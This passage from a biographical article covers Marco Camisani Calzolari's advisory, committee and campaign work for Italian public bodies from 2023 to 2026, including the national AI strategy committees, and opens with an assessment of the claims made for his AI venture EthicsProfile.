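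Giving users control over how an AI system responds is the easiest part. Chatbot makers already let users write standing instructions about tone, length or subjects to avoid. A company could collect a user's values in a questionnaire, store them as a profile and send them to an existing model with each request. Controlling how the system decides is harder because values conflict. A user who asks for both honesty and kindness must decide what the system should do when a truthful answer will hurt, and the system must then apply that choice consistently in cases the user never imagined.

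The claim about how the system thinks is the most ambitious. A user can tell a model to weigh certain considerations before it answers, and the model may write out reasoning that mentions them, but that reasoning doesn't necessarily match the process that produced the answer. A fair test would give the system the same dilemmas under two opposed profiles, several times and in different wording, and check whether its decisions changed in line with the profiles. If only the explanations changed, users would control little beyond the system's language.

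Being "personal" can also conflict with being "ethical". If a user ranks winning above honesty and asks for help misleading a business partner, a system that obeys is personal but hardly ethical, while one that refuses applies a limit on the user's control that somebody at the company chose. The company would need to disclose EthicsProfile's limits before users could judge how much control they had.

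## Work for Italian public bodies, 2023–2026

From 2023 Camisani Calzolari also explained technology on behalf of the Italian state. Biographical accounts describe him as an adviser on digital skills and a designer of initiatives for the Department for Digital Transformation, which handles digital policy within the Prime Minister's administration. They cite no act of appointment and give no end date or fee, so "adviser" could mean a paid job or a few unpaid meetings. Italian law requires public offices to publish the appointment and pay of outside consultants, so an entry in the department's lists would show that he had a contract.

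His connection with Alessio Butti, the politician responsible for digital policy, is better documented. Butti, a senator and an undersecretary in the Prime Minister's office, has been in charge of technological innovation, including AI, since November 2022. He set up both AI committees on which Camisani Calzolari has sat.

### The first AI committee

Italy already had an AI programme for 2022–2024, but it was finished in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. In July 2023 a committee of ministers decided to revise it. A decree of 13 October created the coordination committee, and the Court of Auditors, which checks government acts, registered the decree on 3 November.

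Butti attended the committee's public presentation at the Foreign Press Association in Rome on 9 November. *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a notice from the government's digital agency, AgID, lists the committee's thirteen members. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, coordinated it. The other members included Viviana Acquaviva, an astrophysicist; Paolo Benanti, Pope Francis's adviser on AI; and Maria Chiara Carrozza, president of the National Research Council.

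Camisani Calzolari was the only member whom AgID introduced without a university or research post. It called him a *divulgatore scientifico*, or science communicator. According to his biographies, he had taught at the European University of Rome until that year, so AgID could have called him a lecturer instead.

AgID said the committee consisted of experts of proven competence. Camisani Calzolari's technical record was thin, because his best-known research was the Twitter study, which had done badly when others tested it. He was probably included because he had spent years explaining online fraud to people with no technical training, and a plan that depends on millions of people changing how they work could benefit from someone who knows what they misunderstand.

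### The strategy for 2024–2026

The government had expected a strategy in early 2024. According to AgID (2024), the complete text went online on 22 July, after Antonio Teti had joined the committee as its fourteenth member.

In AgID's *Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026*, the committee says that Italy does AI research well but makes too little use of it. The country ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261, but only 15% of its small and medium-sized firms had started a pilot project with AI that year. Italy also came last in the European Union for graduates in information and communication technology, and fourth from last for basic digital skills, which 45.6% of its citizens had.

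The committee grouped its proposals into four areas:

| Area | Main aim | When results should come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | More investment in basic and applied research suited to Italy's needs | Medium to long term |
| Public administration | More efficient procedures and better services, with guidance for offices that buy AI systems | Short term |
| Business | Help for firms, including the smallest, to adopt AI or develop it | Short term |
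| Training | University courses and doctorates, education for schools and the general public, and retraining for workers | Long term for education, short term for retraining |

Its most important choice is to favour AI made in Italy over imported systems. The committee argues that firms using the same foreign products as their competitors will lose what makes them distinctive. It also argues that most generative AI comes from abroad and carries ideas and values that may not match Italian or European ones, so wide use could make Italian culture more uniform. The committee counts only buying existing products as a form of "not acting", the first risk on its list.

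This is hard to reconcile with the timetable, because the committee wants firms and public offices to benefit quickly. It recommends Italian products that already exist or can be ready soon, but a small firm with few digital skills will probably buy the cheapest product that works, wherever it comes from. If Italian products aren't competitive, the government has to choose between fast adoption and domestic technology, at least for a while.

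Some of the economic evidence is also weak. The committee repeats an estimate that generative AI could raise Italy's GDP by up to 18.2% a year. This probably means that GDP would be up to that much larger once firms had widely adopted the technology, since annual growth of 18.2% isn't plausible. The figure comes from a report by Microsoft, which sells AI, and the consultancy The European House – Ambrosetti.

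The committee is more cautious about jobs, conceding that experts disagree about how AI will affect work. It doubts the catastrophic long-term forecasts and expects new occupations to replace existing ones in the medium term. Because its strategy would speed up that change, it makes retraining a priority. It also advises Italy to help firms comply with the EU's AI Act through guidelines rather than add more rules.

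AgID credits the strategy to the committee as a whole and says a technical secretariat at the agency helped draft it. No part is publicly attributed to Camisani Calzolari.

Parts of the committee's text resemble Camisani Calzolari's earlier work, but the resemblances are not good evidence that he influenced it. The warning against relying on imported AI is similar to his warning in *Impresa 4.0* against leaving digital matters to outside agencies, and the emphasis on technology centred on people is similar to cyberhumanism. AgID was already describing human-centred AI as the goal when it presented the committee in November 2023, and European institutions had used the same language for years. The call to educate the whole population is closest to his own field, but any committee would probably have included it because Italy was near the bottom of the European table for digital skills.

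### The committee of May 2026

Italy's AI law of September 2025 requires the Prime Minister's office to prepare the strategy and update it regularly, in agreement with the national AI authorities and after consulting the ministers for business, universities and defence. The experts can shape the text, but a committee of ministers must approve it at least every two years.

On 10 February 2026 Butti told the Prime Minister that the strategy needed updating and asked her to suggest experts. He then asked the three ministries for one nominee each. The defence ministry was the last to reply, on 5 May, and Butti signed the decree the next day. The decree sets up a new coordination committee to update the strategy for 2026–2028. It is on the website of the Prime Minister's office, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri.

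Camisani Calzolari is one of five of the thirteen members who also served on the first committee. Greco is again the coordinator, and the other three are Benanti, the marketing professor Giuliano Noci and the constitutional lawyer Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta. Four of the eight new members represent the three ministries and the legal department of the Prime Minister's office, none of which had reserved places among the thirteen experts announced in 2023.

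The decree records nominations for other members but not for him, so Butti or the Prime Minister probably chose him. Most of the first committee didn't return, so his reappointment suggests that they were satisfied with him, though it doesn't show what he had contributed.

The list gives an institution for every member except Greco, who appears as coordinator, and Camisani Calzolari. After his name it has only "Comunicazione istituzionale" (institutional communication), the Italian term for how public bodies explain their work and services to citizens. The list omits San Raffaele, where he has taught since 2024 according to his biographies. The decree also gives him the title "Prof.", a normal courtesy for a contract professor.

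The label may mean that Butti wants his help presenting the strategy to the public. It may equally describe his background, because by then he had fronted several government campaigns. The decree gives no member except the coordinator a specific task, so it doesn't show which meaning is correct.

The conditions are strict for someone who comments on technology for a living:

- Members receive no fee, attendance payment or expenses.
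- They work directly under Butti and can question companies, researchers, local authorities, trade associations and unions. They can also ask outside bodies for studies, but can't pay for them.
- They must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not disclose the content of meetings, or the results of the committee's studies, through any channel.
- The committee works for as long as its task requires, but no later than 31 January 2027. Butti can then reactivate it without a new decree and set new subjects and deadlines.

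The secrecy rule covers the committee's work but not its members' opinions, so Camisani Calzolari could tell Italpress in November 2026 that people should use AI with care. But he can't say which proposals he made or opposed. Unless the government publishes a record of the discussions, outsiders will be no better able to identify his contribution than they were in 2024.

Butti can change the membership, including when a potential conflict of interest arises. Camisani Calzolari could have such a conflict if the advice covers support for AI start-ups, because he had founded his AI business EthicsProfile a year earlier. The decree records no conflict for him or anyone else.

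### Public campaigns

Most of Camisani Calzolari's visible work for the Italian state has been as a *testimonial*, the Italian term for a well-known person who appears in a campaign and lends it credibility. Biographies tend to list this work together with advising, which means helping a public body decide what to do and usually happens out of public view.

| Public body | Subject of the campaign | What the public should do |
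| --- | --- | --- |
| Department for Digital Transformation | Punti Digitale Facile, a network of local digital-help centres | Visit a centre for help with online services |
| Prime Minister's office | The electronic identity card, in a campaign called "CIE già" | Use the card to prove their identity online |
| ACN, the national cybersecurity agency | The NIS2 cybersecurity rules | Check whether the rules apply to their organisation, and register |
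| State Police, with Airbnb | Fraud in holiday bookings | Recognise false offers before paying |

The campaign for the help centres suited him best. By the strategy's figures, more than half of Italians lacked basic digital skills, and many of them were more likely to watch television than to read a government website. The identity-card campaign had more to do with policy. Butti had argued in a newspaper interview in March 2023 that the card was more secure than SPID, Italy's other system for logging in to public services, so Camisani Calzolari was helping to promote a preference of the politician he advised. He may have agreed with it, but his part in the campaign doesn't show that he helped to form it.

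NIS2 is a European cybersecurity directive for organisations rather than households. The Italian rules took effect in October 2024 and cover 18 sectors, with obligations mostly for medium-sized and larger firms, according to *Attuazione del decreto NIS* (2025), a presentation by the Cuneo chamber of commerce. The rules apply to an organisation's whole computer infrastructure, whereas the earlier ones covered only the systems behind essential services. Organisations must also take security measures in proportion to their risks and report incidents in more detail.

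Many firms that had never dealt with ACN now had to find out whether they were covered. The agency opened registration on 1 December 2024 and promoted it with short videos. QuotidianoPiù (2025), an Italian news service for professionals, reported that organisations had until 28 February 2025 to register or face fines of up to 0.1% of turnover. The number that registered would be a poor measure of how well Camisani Calzolari explained the rules, because the fines gave firms a stronger reason to register than the videos did.

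For much of this period he was also a correspondent for *Striscia la Notizia*. This helped the government, since viewers who trusted him to expose fraud were more likely to listen when he recommended an identity card. But the government work made him less independent as a correspondent, because he would be in a difficult position if viewers complained that a service he had promoted had stopped working.

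### ACN and the State Police

Biographical accounts say he has served ACN as an expert since August 2024, citing two sources. One is an ACN notice about its second NIS2 video, on the registration that opened on 1 December. It fits the August date but concerns a campaign rather than the post. The Italian Government's *Presentation of National Cybersecurity Agency’s annual report to Parliament* (2024), the other source, is a notice about a press conference on 24 April, before the post began. It names him as one of four participants, along with the undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano, the chair of Parliament's security committee, Lorenzo Guerini, and ACN's director general, Bruno Frattasi. It describes Camisani Calzolari as a university professor and an author of papers on digital marketing and communication, and mentions no position at the agency.

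He was therefore working publicly with ACN more than three months before the reported start of his appointment. The August date could be right if the agency formalised the relationship that summer, but only a contract or a notice of appointment from ACN could confirm it. It is also unclear what he was an expert in, though his part in the NIS2 campaign suggests communication rather than network security.

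Camisani Calzolari is better described as the face of police campaigns on online safety than as the official spokesperson of the State Police, the title some accounts give him. A police spokesperson answers journalists' questions on behalf of the force and can commit it to a position. When the Rimini police headquarters announced the campaign with Airbnb, it called him a *testimonial*. Somebody writing in English could easily have translated that word as "spokesperson", which in advertising can also mean a celebrity who promotes a brand.

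In September 2024 the Italian press reported that he had become an honorary police officer, and the police website on online crime also announced the title. In *Terme di Caracalla*, a notice about a ceremony in Rome, the Polizia di Stato says it created the title in 2020 to recognise people outside its ranks whose actions show closeness to its values. Recipients join the roll of the national police association and become "ambassadors" for lawful behaviour. The notice mentions no police powers or duties.

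### The European code of practice

In October 2024, according to biographical accounts, Camisani Calzolari joined the European Commission's working group on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code helps companies that make models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots, comply with the AI Act.

The source given for his membership is a biography on a University of Pavia website, filed under July 2017. It can't document something that happened seven years later, unless somebody has since replaced the file. The claim is still plausible, because the process was open to many people, and nearly 1,000 attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. Independent chairs wrote the drafts, and participants, divided among four working groups, could comment on them, so taking part would not have made him an author of the code.

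### Honours

Most of his known honours date from 2024. On 14 May he became a knight of the Order of the Star of Italy, which rewards people who promote Italy's relations with other countries. The Italian President's website lists him among the order's members. Some biographies call him a "Knight of the Italian Republic", but that suggests a separate honour, the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic.

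The Italian Chamber of Commerce and Industry for the UK gave him its Keynes Sraffa Award the same year, and in December the University of Tuscia in Viterbo awarded him its seal for his work in spreading knowledge. He had also applied for the Freedom of the City of London, a largely ceremonial status, in June 2022, but the list of applicants doesn't show whether he received it.
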